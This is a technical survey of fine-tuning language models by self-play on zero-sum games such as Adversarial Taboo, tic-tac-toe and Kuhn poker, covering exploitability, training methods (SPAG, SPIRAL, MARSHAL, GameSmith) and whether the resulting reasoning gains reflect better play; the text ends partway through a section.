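# Robustness of language models fine-tuned by self-play on zero-sum word and board games

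## Self-play, zero-sum games and what robustness means

In self-play, a game-playing program trains against a copy of itself, and a learning algorithm adjusts it according to who won. The method produced the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s and the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Since 2024, several research groups have applied it to language models, using small games such as Adversarial Taboo (a word game), tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker (poker with three cards). Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *SPIRAL* that such training raised average scores on reasoning benchmarks by up to about 10 percentage points. A model with better reasoning scores may still lose to an opponent it has never played, and a few definitions from game theory help state this risk precisely.

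### Value, best response and exploitability

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move or utterance in each situation of the game. Here, a policy is a language model together with its prompt. A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. When player 1 follows policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 follows $\pi_2$, player 1's average payoff is $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and player 2's is $u_2 = -u_1$.

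John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value $v$:

$$v = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

On the left, player 1 commits to a policy first and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 commits first. The two numbers are equal, so a player who chooses well loses nothing by revealing the policy in advance. An equilibrium policy for player 1 guarantees at least $v$ on average against any opponent, and one for player 2 guarantees at least $-v$.

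The best response to $\pi_1$, written $b(\pi_1)$, is the opposing policy that scores highest against it. Exploitability measures how much that opponent gains from the flaws of $\pi_1$:

$$e_1(\pi_1) = v - u_1(\pi_1, b(\pi_1))$$

The first term is the payoff player 1 could have guaranteed, and the second is the payoff player 1 gets against the worst possible opponent. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) expresses the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the best response's payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for any other policy.

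A language model usually plays both seats. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, therefore average over the two:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,e_1(\pi_1) + e_2(\pi_2)\,] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,u_2(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)) + u_1(b(\pi_2), \pi_2)\,]$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the model's policies in the two seats, and $e_2$ is the exploitability of the second. The value $v$ cancels because it enters once with each sign. A tester can therefore compute exploitability without solving the game, but needs the two best responses, which take a lot of computation. An exact calculation requires traversing the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call that barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and out of reach for the no-limit version, which has about 10^160.

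### Rock-paper-scissors

If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and the equilibrium policy plays each move with probability 1/3.

A player who always chooses rock draws every game against its own copy and averages 0, the value of the game, but it loses every game to a player who always chooses paper and averages −1. Its exploitability is therefore 1, the highest the game allows. The equilibrium policy also averages 0 against its own copy, so self-play scores cannot distinguish the best policy in the game from one of the worst. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had this problem when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a strictly competitive version of a negotiation game. Since the average self-play score in a zero-sum game is always zero, they tested the model against GPT-4 instead and found that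 it did not improve against that opponent.

An equilibrium policy can fail to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it wins only a third of its games against a player who always chooses rock, while always choosing paper would win all of them. A modest score against a weak opponent therefore does not by itself show that a policy is fragile.

Training against only the latest copy can also make a model cycle through strategies without becoming less exploitable. Suppose the model starts by always playing rock, and each round of training finds the best response to the current model. It switches to always playing paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each checkpoint (a copy saved during training) wins every game against the previous checkpoint but loses every game to the one before that, as scissors does to rock. The model's exploitability stays at 1 throughout.

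Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the failure to self-play's assumption that a policy which beats the latest copy also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption holds in a transitive game, where each policy has a single rating and the difference in ratings determines the result. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and note that few games are purely one or the other. Cycles often arise when players move at the same time or hold hidden information, which is a reason to expect more trouble in Kuhn poker than in tic-tac-toe.

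*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports the same cycle in training runs on a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors. The cycle appeared under plain self-play, but not when opponents were drawn evenly from all past policies. With the latter method, checkpoints on average won more than they lost against earlier checkpoints.

Past policies are useful in another way, which an older procedure called fictitious play brings out. In each round, both players choose the best response to the opponent's whole record of past moves. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors: rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in ever longer runs. The formula for the counts gives these figures:

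| Rounds played | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Latest move | Exploitability of always playing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 / 3 / 5 | 0.222 | scissors | 1 |
| 900 | 280 / 300 / 320 | 0.022 | scissors | 1 |

After 900 rounds, the average of past play is close to one third each of rock, paper and scissors. A player who copies only the latest move, scissors, still loses every game to rock.

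Even the average strategy can converge slowly. In rock-paper-scissors, its exploitability shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Wang constructs a game with ten moves per player in which exploitability shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root, so each halving takes roughly eight times as many.

These patterns also occur outside fictitious play. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a broad family of learning rules in zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the available moves. They analysed an idealised version in which learning runs continuously rather than in discrete steps. The time average of the policies converges to equilibrium, but the current policies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started. Discrete steps can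 make this worse. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) recounts a result that the current policies drift away from such an equilibrium under multiplicative weights, a popular learning rule.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Theorems do exist that say self-play works. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns only from games against itself and ends with policies close to equilibrium. They measure closeness against the worst-case opponent, although no such opponent ever appears in training. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of games that suffices is

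$$\frac{H^4 S^2 A B}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a game, $S$ the number of possible situations, $A$ and $B$ the numbers of moves open to the two players, and $\epsilon$ the gap from equilibrium that the user will tolerate, summed over both seats. Liao and colleagues cite this line of work for the claim that self-play yields optimal policies "given sufficient model capacity and compute". That short phrase covers a good deal.

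One condition is averaging, meaning that the theorem applies to a randomised policy that draws on the whole run and need not resemble the last policy. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) reduces the number of games required, but its guarantee also applies to a mixture over training episodes.

Self-play also needs exploration. Bai and Jin's algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of moves it has rarely tried, so both players eventually visit every part of the game that could matter. Without some form of exploration, two copies of a model that share a habit are never tested against an opponent that lacks it.

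The algorithm also keeps a table with a separate entry for every combination of situation and moves, so it can correct one entry without changing the others. Neural networks have no such table, and Bai and Jin leave open whether similar results hold for them. According to *DiffFP* (2025), self-play can converge if each round of learning finds a best response. In practice, learning may settle on a reply that is only decent, or the network may be unable to represent the best one.

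Fine-tuning a language model by self-play need not meet any of these conditions. Liu and colleagues trained their SPIRAL models for 400 steps with 128 samples per step, or 51,200 samples. One model played both seats and explored only by sampling its own responses. In tic-tac-toe, the software reads one of at most nine squares from each response, and a table of the whole game would be small. In a word game, the text is the move, and $A$ and $B$ become too large for the formula above to give a useful guarantee. If a developer then deploys the last checkpoint, the averaging theorems do not cover it.

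The last checkpoint is not necessarily bad. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability for five large games over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods built on fictitious play and related ideas did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods, the family to which most reinforcement learning of language models belongs. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, also prove that with a suitable penalty term, at least one policy during training comes close to the equilibrium of the penalised game. This does not guarantee that the last policy is close, so a developer would have to measure exploitability to know which checkpoint to keep.

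This kind of penalty seems to matter in practice too. Both training methods in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) pull the policy towards an anchor, either uniform random play or a moving average of the model's own past parameters. The objective Liu and colleagues give for SPIRAL has no such penalty. None of the favourable results concerns a language model, so they justify testing the last checkpoint but not trusting it without tests.

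### Tests in order of severity

A policy is robust to the extent that it keeps playing well against opponents it did not train with. Exploitability is the limiting case. Nobody can compute it exactly for a word game, so testers use samples of opponents instead. The table lists these roughly from mildest to most severe. In every row, the model under test is a frozen policy, meaning it no longer learns.

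| Opponent | What a bad result reveals | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Illegal moves, broken output | Nearly everything: constant rock passes |
| Earlier checkpoints | Cycling, or forgetting | Weaknesses that all checkpoints share |
| Held-out opponents, absent from training and not built to beat this policy | Reliance on the habits of the training partner | Flaws that these opponents do not happen to punish |
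| Unfamiliar attack styles, such as persistent bluffing | A gap in a skill the tester can name | Attacks that the tester did not think of |
| A trained adversary, which learns only to beat this policy | A minimum for its exploitability | Whether longer training would find more |

The order is not strict, since a weak held-out opponent is easier to beat than a good checkpoint. The choice of checkpoints also matters, because in the rock-paper-scissors cycle a policy that has learned nothing lasting wins 100% of its games if it is tested only against the previous checkpoint. Liu and colleagues give SPIRAL's win rate against its own copy from 16 steps earlier: 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. They take this as a sign that the opponent kept pace with the learner, but figures so close to 50% would also fit a policy that had stopped improving.

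Results against a strong held-out opponent can badly understate a weakness. Timbers and colleagues used a standard policy-gradient method to train a policy for Leduc poker, a small research version of the game. The policy lost 0.72 a game to a strong opponent that approximates equilibrium play. Exact best responses won 2.39 a game from it, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than best responses won from a player choosing at random. The strong opponent played safely and did not target this policy's particular faults.

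An adversary trained to beat a policy exposes a real weakness if it wins, but if it fails, the policy may be sound or the adversary may have learned poorly. Bai, Jin and Yu prove that learning a best response to a fixed opponent can be computationally intractable in the worst case. The amount of training an adversary needs also indicates how hard the policy is to beat, which exploitability alone does not measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is hard to beat, yet it is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

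### New opponents, new games and benchmarks

Robustness to new opponents is tested by changing the opponent while keeping the game the same. Transfer to new games is tested under different rules, and transfer to reasoning benchmarks is tested without an opponent. Liu and colleagues report all three for SPIRAL. Their model trained on three games won 54.3% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a model it had not trained with, which is a test of robustness to a new opponent. Its 31.6% win rate in Snake against the same model reflects both a new opponent and a new game. For transfer to reasoning, one model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

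Having one of the three does not guarantee having the others. A lookup table that picks each move of rock-paper-scissors at random a third of the time is perfectly robust in that game but cannot add two numbers. A model that has become better at algebra may still bluff so predictably that an attentive opponent can beat it.

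## How language models are trained by self-play on games

Methods for training language models by self-play differ mainly in where the opponent comes from and in how they divide credit for a game's result among the responses that led to it. SPAG (2024), SPIRAL (2025), MARSHAL (2025) and GameSmith (2026) are among the examples that show how much these choices can vary.

Researchers also use "self-play" for systems such as Absolute Zero (2025), in which a model writes its own problems and then solves them. Their reward comes from running code rather than from beating an opponent, so they are a separate subject.

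### Rules of the training games

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker receives a target word and tries to make a defender say it without realising. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but may not say it. The defender tries to work out the word and may guess once, starting the guess with "I know the word!" The defender wins if the guess is correct and loses if it is wrong. If nobody has won after a set number of turns, the game is a draw.

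*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes several sample games. In one, the target is "momentum". The attacker asks which property keeps a ball moving in the same direction, and the defender answers with the word and loses. In another, the attacker describes a panda so fully that the defender guesses it. Software settles each game by searching the text for the target and its related forms, such as plurals, which sometimes gives odd results. One defender said "vaccination" when the target was "vaccine" and went on to win. Another guessed "rays" for "ray", and the guess counted.

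In Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. The third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one more chip, and after a check the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can fold, giving up the pot, or call by matching it. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains one chip, or two if a bet was called. With perfect play on both sides, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The game is small enough for a tester to compute exploitability exactly.

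Bluffing matters even in so small a game. A player who holds the Queen and faces a bet loses one chip by folding. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King. Suppose the opponent always bets with the King and bets with the Jack with probability $q$. Calling then yields, on average,

$$\frac{2(q-1)}{q+1}$$

chips, which is better than folding only if $q$ is above 1/3. The right reply depends on how often this particular opponent bluffs, and a model that has played only itself has only its own rate of bluffing to learn from.

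Scoring can change the game as well. Liu and colleagues reward only a win, a draw or a loss, regardless of how many chips are won or lost. In a single hand, this would make folding pointless, because a call could not lose more than a fold. Their version evidently runs over several hands, since earlier rounds and remaining chips come up in the reasoning traces they quote. A player who is ahead may then benefit from playing more safely, and the known solution of the one-hand game does not apply directly.

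In Simple Negotiation, two players hold tokens for wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, and trade them through offers and counteroffers. Each player values the tokens differently, so a trade can leave both better off. The game is zero-sum only because of its scoring, which gives one player +1 and the other −1, or both 0. Liu and colleagues do not state how the software picks the winner, but comparing how much each player's holdings gained in value would fit their description.

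Tic-tac-toe, which three of the four programs use, ends in a draw if both sides play correctly.

### SPAG: offline training on won games

Cheng and colleagues applied their method, SPAG, to two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. They could not rely on either to follow the rules of Adversarial Taboo, so they first trained both to imitate GPT-4. GPT-4 played itself once for each of the 30,000 most frequent words on a list, with a limit of three to eight turns per game. The models then learned to reproduce the winning player's utterances, whether that player was the attacker or the defender. A penalty for moving away from its original version protected each model's general language ability. Beyond about 5,000 games, more imitation data did little to improve reasoning scores.

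Three rounds of self-play followed, each with the same steps:

1. Save a copy of the current model.
2. Let the copy play itself once for each word on the full list of 50,000, for at most five turns.
3. Set aside the draws and sort the remaining games by winner.
4. Update the model on the winners' utterances.

This training is offline because the games come from a copy of the model that stays fixed while the model changes. Generating new conversations after every small update would have taken much more computation. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite the prompts in eight ways so that the model would not depend on one wording of the rules.

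A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and this reward is divided among the turns so that each turn receives 0.8 times as much as the next. Later utterances receive more credit because they are closer to the slip or guess that decided the game. If the shares add up to 1, as Cheng and colleagues intend, the winner of a three-turn game receives 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. (The denominator in their printed formula is slightly different and would make this total 0.83.) The only utterance in a one-turn win receives all the credit, while the last utterance of a five-turn win receives only 0.30. The scheme therefore favours quick wins, and conversations became shorter from round to round.

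Training lowers the following loss:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = &-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacker won}}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(u_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_t)}\,A_t - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big] \\
&-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{defender won}}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(v_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v_t)}\,A_t - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big] \\
&-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{instructions}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]
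\end{aligned}
$$

$u_t$ and $v_t$ are the attacker's and the defender's utterances in turn $t$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the saved copy that produced the games. Each probability depends on the conversation so far and on that player's prompt. $A_t$ is the winner's share of the credit for the turn. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's. In the last line, $x$ is an ordinary instruction and $y$ is its answer, taken from a set of 52,000 pairs. Cheng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.5.

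This objective trains the model to make the winners' utterances more probable, in proportion to their credit, while staying close to the copy and still answering ordinary instructions well. The fraction in each sum starts at 1, so if an update doubles the probability of an utterance with a credit of 0.41, that utterance's term grows from 0.41 to 0.82.

The KL penalty slows change but cannot add variety. It is measured against the copy of the model that generated the games, so if that copy never produces a certain kind of question, the penalty does not encourage the model to produce it. This reference copy also changes each round, so the instruction data is the main protection against gradual drift.

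Cheng and colleagues left the losers' utterances out of the training loss because negative credit made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability. As a result, no update directly lowers the probability of a losing utterance. The training loss also omits draws. A defender who avoids every trap but never guesses earns a draw, so training rewards good guesses but gives no credit for only avoiding traps.

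### SPIRAL: online training with a baseline for each role

SPIRAL trains a model online, with no imitation stage. The model plays both seats with its current parameters, which are updated after every batch of games, so it never plays against an older saved copy. The prompt states which seat the model occupies. In each turn, the model receives a description of the game, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move, which the software extracts. The reward arrives only when the game is over.

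The update uses REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. It pushes the probability of each response up or down in proportion to a number known as the advantage:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{t \in T_p} A_{G,p}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p, G)\Big]$$

In this formula, $y_t$ is a complete response, including the reasoning, $s_t$ is the state of game $G$, and $T_p$ is the set of turns in which player $p$ moved. The advantage is the same for every turn a player took in a game, so if the player won despite a blunder, training makes the blunder more probable along with the good moves. Over many games this should average out, because blunders occur more often in lost games.

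The simplest advantage would be the result itself. But a player who moves first in tic-tac-toe wins more often at equal skill, so part of each win reflects the seat. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of results, or baseline, for each combination of game and role, and subtract it:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\, b_{G,p} + 0.05\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

where $R_p$ is the player's result. Suppose the baseline in tic-tac-toe currently stands at 0.20 for the first player and −0.20 for the second. One more game changes the figures as follows:

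| Winner | Role | New baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | First | 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24 | 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 |
| First player | Second | 0.95 × (−0.20) + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.24 | −1 + 0.24 = −0.76 |
| Second player | First | 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.14 | −1 − 0.14 = −1.14 |
| Second player | Second | 0.95 × (−0.20) + 0.05 × 1 = −0.14 | 1 + 0.14 = 1.14 |

A win for the second player, which is less expected, changes the model one and a half times as much as a win for the first. Each result loses half its weight after about 14 games.

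The two baselines for a game are always negatives of each other, because both start at zero and one player's result is the negative of the other's. A single average over both roles would stay at zero and correct nothing, so each role needs its own baseline.

Before the first update, the second player won 57.3% of self-play games, but by step 400 the first player was winning 62.4%. Meanwhile, the average game grew from 1.69 to 9.55 moves. Since nobody can complete a line in tic-tac-toe before the fifth move, many of the early games probably ended with an illegal move. That would also explain the second player's early lead, as the first player has the first chance to make an illegal move.

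### The collapse of reasoning traces

When Liu and colleagues trained the model without the role baselines, its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per response to almost nothing, until it produced bare moves such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, responses stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

Liu and colleagues date the collapse inconsistently, placing it after 200 steps in their introduction but within 100 in their results. In their appendix, the mathematics score crashes at around step 150, just when the reasoning traces disappear, and the gradients fall to almost zero after step 200. These figures are compatible if the traces start to shrink before step 100 and learning stops altogether after step 200. That is a reconstruction, however, and the safer conclusion is only that the collapse was complete soon after step 200.

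The cause of the collapse is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues attribute it to noise in the updates, which they think pushes the model towards a degenerate policy. Their comparison shows that the baselines prevented the collapse, but the baselines may not have removed much noise. If the first player wins 62.4% of games and there are no draws, the first player's average result is about 0.25, and subtracting it lowers the mean squared advantage by only 6%. At step 128 of the run with baselines, the seats were almost even, at 48.7% and 51.3%, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Those percentages pool the three games, though, and a single game may have been much more lopsided.

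Another experiment suggests that the collapse is not inevitable. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a similar correction from their method, and the model scored lower in most tests but did not collapse. It had learned to reason before it played any games, which may have protected it.

Self-play scores average zero however badly both sides play, so they would not reveal this kind of collapse. Anyone who trains or tests such a model should therefore record response length as well as results.

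### MARSHAL: credit for each turn

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, separately and together. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Its players share one score, so only tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are zero-sum.

Their starting point was GRPO (Group-Relative Policy Optimization), a method that compares each result with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. In its simplest extension to games, every turn of a game receives the same credit, and first players share a group with second players. Yuan and colleagues changed both of these features. For each turn $k$ of a game with $K$ turns, they add up the rewards from that turn to the end and subtract an average for the same role $p$:

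$$R_k = r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_K, \qquad A_k = R_k - \bar{R}_p$$

$\bar{R}_p$ is the average of the sums from all turns of all games that this role played in the batch. Unlike SPIRAL's running baseline, which carries over results from earlier batches, this average reflects only the current policy. However, it requires enough games of each kind in every batch.

An existing version of GRPO rescales each reward separately and then adds up the results. Yuan and colleagues argue that this treats very different kinds of rewards as if they came from one distribution. They instead add the rewards first and then subtract the average, without dividing by the standard deviation.

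In the zero-sum games, turn-level credit changes less than its name suggests. A win or a loss arrives with the last reward, so $R_k$ contains the same result for every turn, and a blunder in a won game still shares the credit for the win. Turns differ only because of two additional rewards. The first concerns format: a valid move earns 0.05, while an invalid one costs 10 and ends the game. The second depends on the length $l$ of the response:

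$$r_{\text{length}} = 0.5 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{l - 11}{2048 - 11}\right)$$

The printed formula gives a bonus for short responses, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as a penalty for long ones. The bonus is 0.5 at a length of 11, about 0.26 at a length of 1,000, and zero at 2,048 or more.

These bonuses can rival the result of the game. After scaling, a win at tic-tac-toe is worth 2 points and a loss −2. The first player can take up to five turns and could in theory collect 2.75 points for short, valid responses, though a model that reasons at length will collect much less. Because both players can earn a bonus on each turn they take, the total reward is no longer strictly zero-sum, and a policy could learn to prolong a game that it should win quickly. A true penalty would instead encourage shorter games. In either case, a tester who wants to measure exploitability should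 use only the payoffs of the game itself.

### GameSmith: many games and a shared baseline

A separate baseline for each game and role is practical when there are only three games. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hundreds of game versions, most of which it played only a few times. They first had to produce the games and then find a baseline that worked with so little data on each.

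Li and colleagues derived three templates from SPIRAL's games, and language models wrote the new games within them. The templates are placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards, and trading resources. In each template, fixed code assigns the rewards and controls what each player can see. The generated code determines only whether a move is legal, what position follows, and who has won. One model designs the rules in plain language and another writes the code. If a test fails, the second model gets a limited number of attempts to repair the code.

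Most of the tests run two versions of a game from the same random seed, with the same source of moves, and compare the outcomes. Every outcome must stay the same if only the game's notation has changed, but at least one must differ if a rule has changed. Other tests check that games end, that rewards sum to zero, that hidden information stays hidden and that a simple reference player can play.

A game could pass these checks without following its written rules, so a model from another family writes the game again without seeing the first version. The game is rejected if the two versions ever produce different outcomes. Two models could still misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. Li and colleagues also compared ten of the accepted games with their rules by hand. A final test removes games that duplicate an earlier one.

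The process yielded 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three make 29 families. Of their 336 variants, 86 change the rules, such as by forbidding the centre square on the first move, and 77 change the size, such as by using a five-by-five board. The other 173, about half, change only the notation, so the game itself is the same. Some of the rule changes are also slight. The mildest altered the outcome in only 2% of paired games, while the most drastic altered it in all of them.

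Training then has two stages. In the first, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to reproduce its reasoning and moves. This distillation resembles SPAG's imitation of GPT-4. In the second stage, the smaller model plays against a copy of its current self. Each training step samples a set of variants and plays each one five times, with a new notation every time.

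SPIRAL's running baseline would adapt too slowly here. Because it starts at zero and each game contributes only 5%, five games close just 23% of the gap between the baseline and the true average. Li and colleagues replace it with an estimator named CRAB, which combines two sources:

$$b_i = \frac{(K-1)\,\bar{y} + \kappa\, m}{(K-1) + \kappa}$$

$K$ is the number of games in the current batch with the same rules, size and seat, regardless of notation, and $\bar{y}$ is the average result of those games, excluding game $i$. The second source, $m$, is a prediction from a linear model that Li and colleagues fit to the results of all earlier batches, with a separate weight for each rule setting, size and seat. The linear model can therefore estimate the average for a combination of rules, size and seat that the language model has never played. The constant $\kappa$ determines how much the prediction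 counts, and is 4 in the main runs.

Suppose the first player's results in the five games of one variant are win, win, loss, draw and win. For the first of these games, the other four average 0.25. If the linear model predicts 0.05, the baseline is

$$b = \frac{4 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.05}{8} = 0.15$$

and the win has an advantage of 0.85. With more games in the batch, the observed average would count for more. With fewer, the baseline would lean on the prediction.

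CRAB also subtracts a multiple of an estimate of the position's value before the move. The template computes this estimate from the information visible to the player. Unlike MARSHAL's method, this gives different turns of a zero-sum game different credit for the same result. For example, a move made when a win is almost certain receives less credit than one made in an even position. The estimate does not depend on the move the player chooses, so subtracting it does not bias the gradient, even when the estimate is wrong.

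When Li and colleagues used SPIRAL's baseline on the full set of games, reasoning scores peaked early and then fell, staying well below their starting point for most of the run. The best checkpoint usually came within the first 40 steps. CRAB gave higher scores on all four models tested. Since CRAB adds both the shared prediction and the value of the position, this comparison does not show how much each contributes.

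### The opponents in training and what they leave out

In all four programs, the opponent during self-play is a version of the model under training:

| Program | Games the model imitates first | Opponent during self-play |
|---|---|---|
| SPAG | GPT-4 against itself | A copy from the start of the current round |
| SPIRAL | None | The current model |
| MARSHAL | None | The current model, which is the teammate in Mini Hanabi |
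| GameSmith | Qwen3-32B against itself | The current model |

None of these procedures uses a different model or checkpoints from earlier rounds as opponents. Liu and colleagues argue that a continually improving opponent prevents the learner from overfitting to a static strategy. It does prevent the learner from relying on the faults of one fixed opponent, but the learner can still rely on habits that both copies of the model share.

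In Kuhn poker, for example, if the model bets only with the King, its copy learns to fold the Queen whenever it faces a bet. A bluff with the Jack would then succeed against every Queen, and training would reinforce the bluff if the model happened to try it. But if the model bluffs only once in 100,000 opportunities, a bluff may never appear in SPIRAL's 51,200 samples, and the model would first face one after training.

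In tic-tac-toe, the gaps in self-play training are positions the model has not seen. If both copies always open in the centre, neither learns how to answer a corner opening. A weak opponent can cause as much difficulty as a strong one, because a poor move may lead to a position that two competent copies never reach. This applies to both MARSHAL's policy and SPIRAL's.

Training on SPAG's word game leaves out much more. The model never plays against GPT-4 and only imitates one side of games that GPT-4 played against itself. In the four games that Cheng and colleagues print from the imitation stage and the first round of self-play, every attacker opens with "let's begin". The defenders mostly answer in full, helpful sentences, which gives the attacker plenty of chances to win. Several attackers hint so plainly that the defender only has to name the word. These are a few chosen examples, but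 they suggest a narrow range of conversation. A defender who replies in single words, or an attacker who tells a long story and asks nothing, could be quite new to the model. Each self-play game also stops after five turns, so the model could have seen longer games only during imitation.

GameSmith varies the games far more than it varies the opponents. A rule that forbids the centre square forces both copies of the model into openings they might otherwise ignore, so the model meets more kinds of position. But its habits can carry over from one game to the next. If the model learned from Qwen3-32B to bet only with strong cards, both copies may do so in every betting game, and none of the variants would then give it practice against a bluffer.

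## Whether better reasoning scores show better play

All four programs report higher scores on reasoning benchmarks as a main result. Treating those scores as evidence of better play assumes that self-play caused the gain and that what the model learned also helps it against new opponents.

### How much self-play adds

SPAG and GameSmith put an imitation stage before self-play, so readers can compare their scores stage by stage. SPIRAL has no such stage, but as a control, Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of their models to imitate 25,000 winning game records from the larger model Qwen3-32B.

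| Program and model | Untrained | After imitation or similar training | After self-play | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAG, LLaMA-2-7B | 49.17 | 51.20 | 52.58 | 1.38 |
| SPAG, Baichuan-2-13B | 54.21 | 55.80 | 56.75 | 0.95 |
| SPIRAL, Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 (separate copy) | 44.5 | 4.8 |
| GameSmith, Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 2.4 |
| GameSmith, GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 0.3 |

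Each program averages a different set of benchmarks, so only figures within a row are comparable.

In SPAG, LLaMA-2-7B's reasoning score rose by 3.41 points. Imitating GPT-4's games accounts for 1.05 points and further training on ordinary instructions for 0.98. The remaining 1.38 came during three rounds of self-play, but those rounds also included instruction data. After one round, the model scored 51.69, only half a point above the control without self-play. Extra instruction data probably does not explain the later rise, because the original model trained on instructions alone peaked at 50.82 after two passes and fell to 50.08 after the third.

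It is less clear that the players need to compete. Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure with two cooperative guessing games. Self-play on Twenty Questions raised the average from 46.43 to 47.79, nearly as much as the first round of Adversarial Taboo did, but the starting average was below the untrained model's. Self-play on Guess My City lowered the average from 49.46 to 48.78.

GameSmith's large gain comes mostly from distillation. On Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating the teacher's games added 17.0 points, and self-play added 2.4. Most of those 17.0 points did not depend on games. When Li and colleagues instead had the same teacher solve logic, tracking and mathematics problems, and trained on an equal amount of its reasoning, the model reached 60.8. This comparison favors the non-game data, because the problem set came with correct answers and included only solutions that matched them. On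 Mistral-Nemo, though, the non-game data gave 53.7 and the games only 47.9.

The gain also required little data. With about 1,000 game records the average was already 62.3, and adding more records made little difference. Adding more families of games raised the average from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23. Training on so few records seems more likely to change how a model uses what it knows than to teach it much that is new, although the effect of variety suggests that the content of the games matters too.

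SPIRAL offers the best evidence that self-play itself improves reasoning scores. The self-play model's lead over the imitation model held across three random seeds, at 44.5 ± 0.5 against 39.6 ± 0.4, and doubling the number of game records left the imitation model at 39.7. But better imitation data might have closed the gap. On SPIRAL's six mathematics tests, the untrained model averages 32.4 and the self-play model 42.9. On a similar set, Li and colleagues measured 32.5 for the same untrained model and 45.7 after distillation on their games, before any self-play. This shows that a gain of this size does not require self-play, but the settings differ too much in detail to show that distillation is better.

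### Learning how to answer

A benchmark score depends on whether the model's answer is right and whether the scoring software can find it. A model can therefore raise its score by learning to finish its reasoning and state its answer in the expected form.

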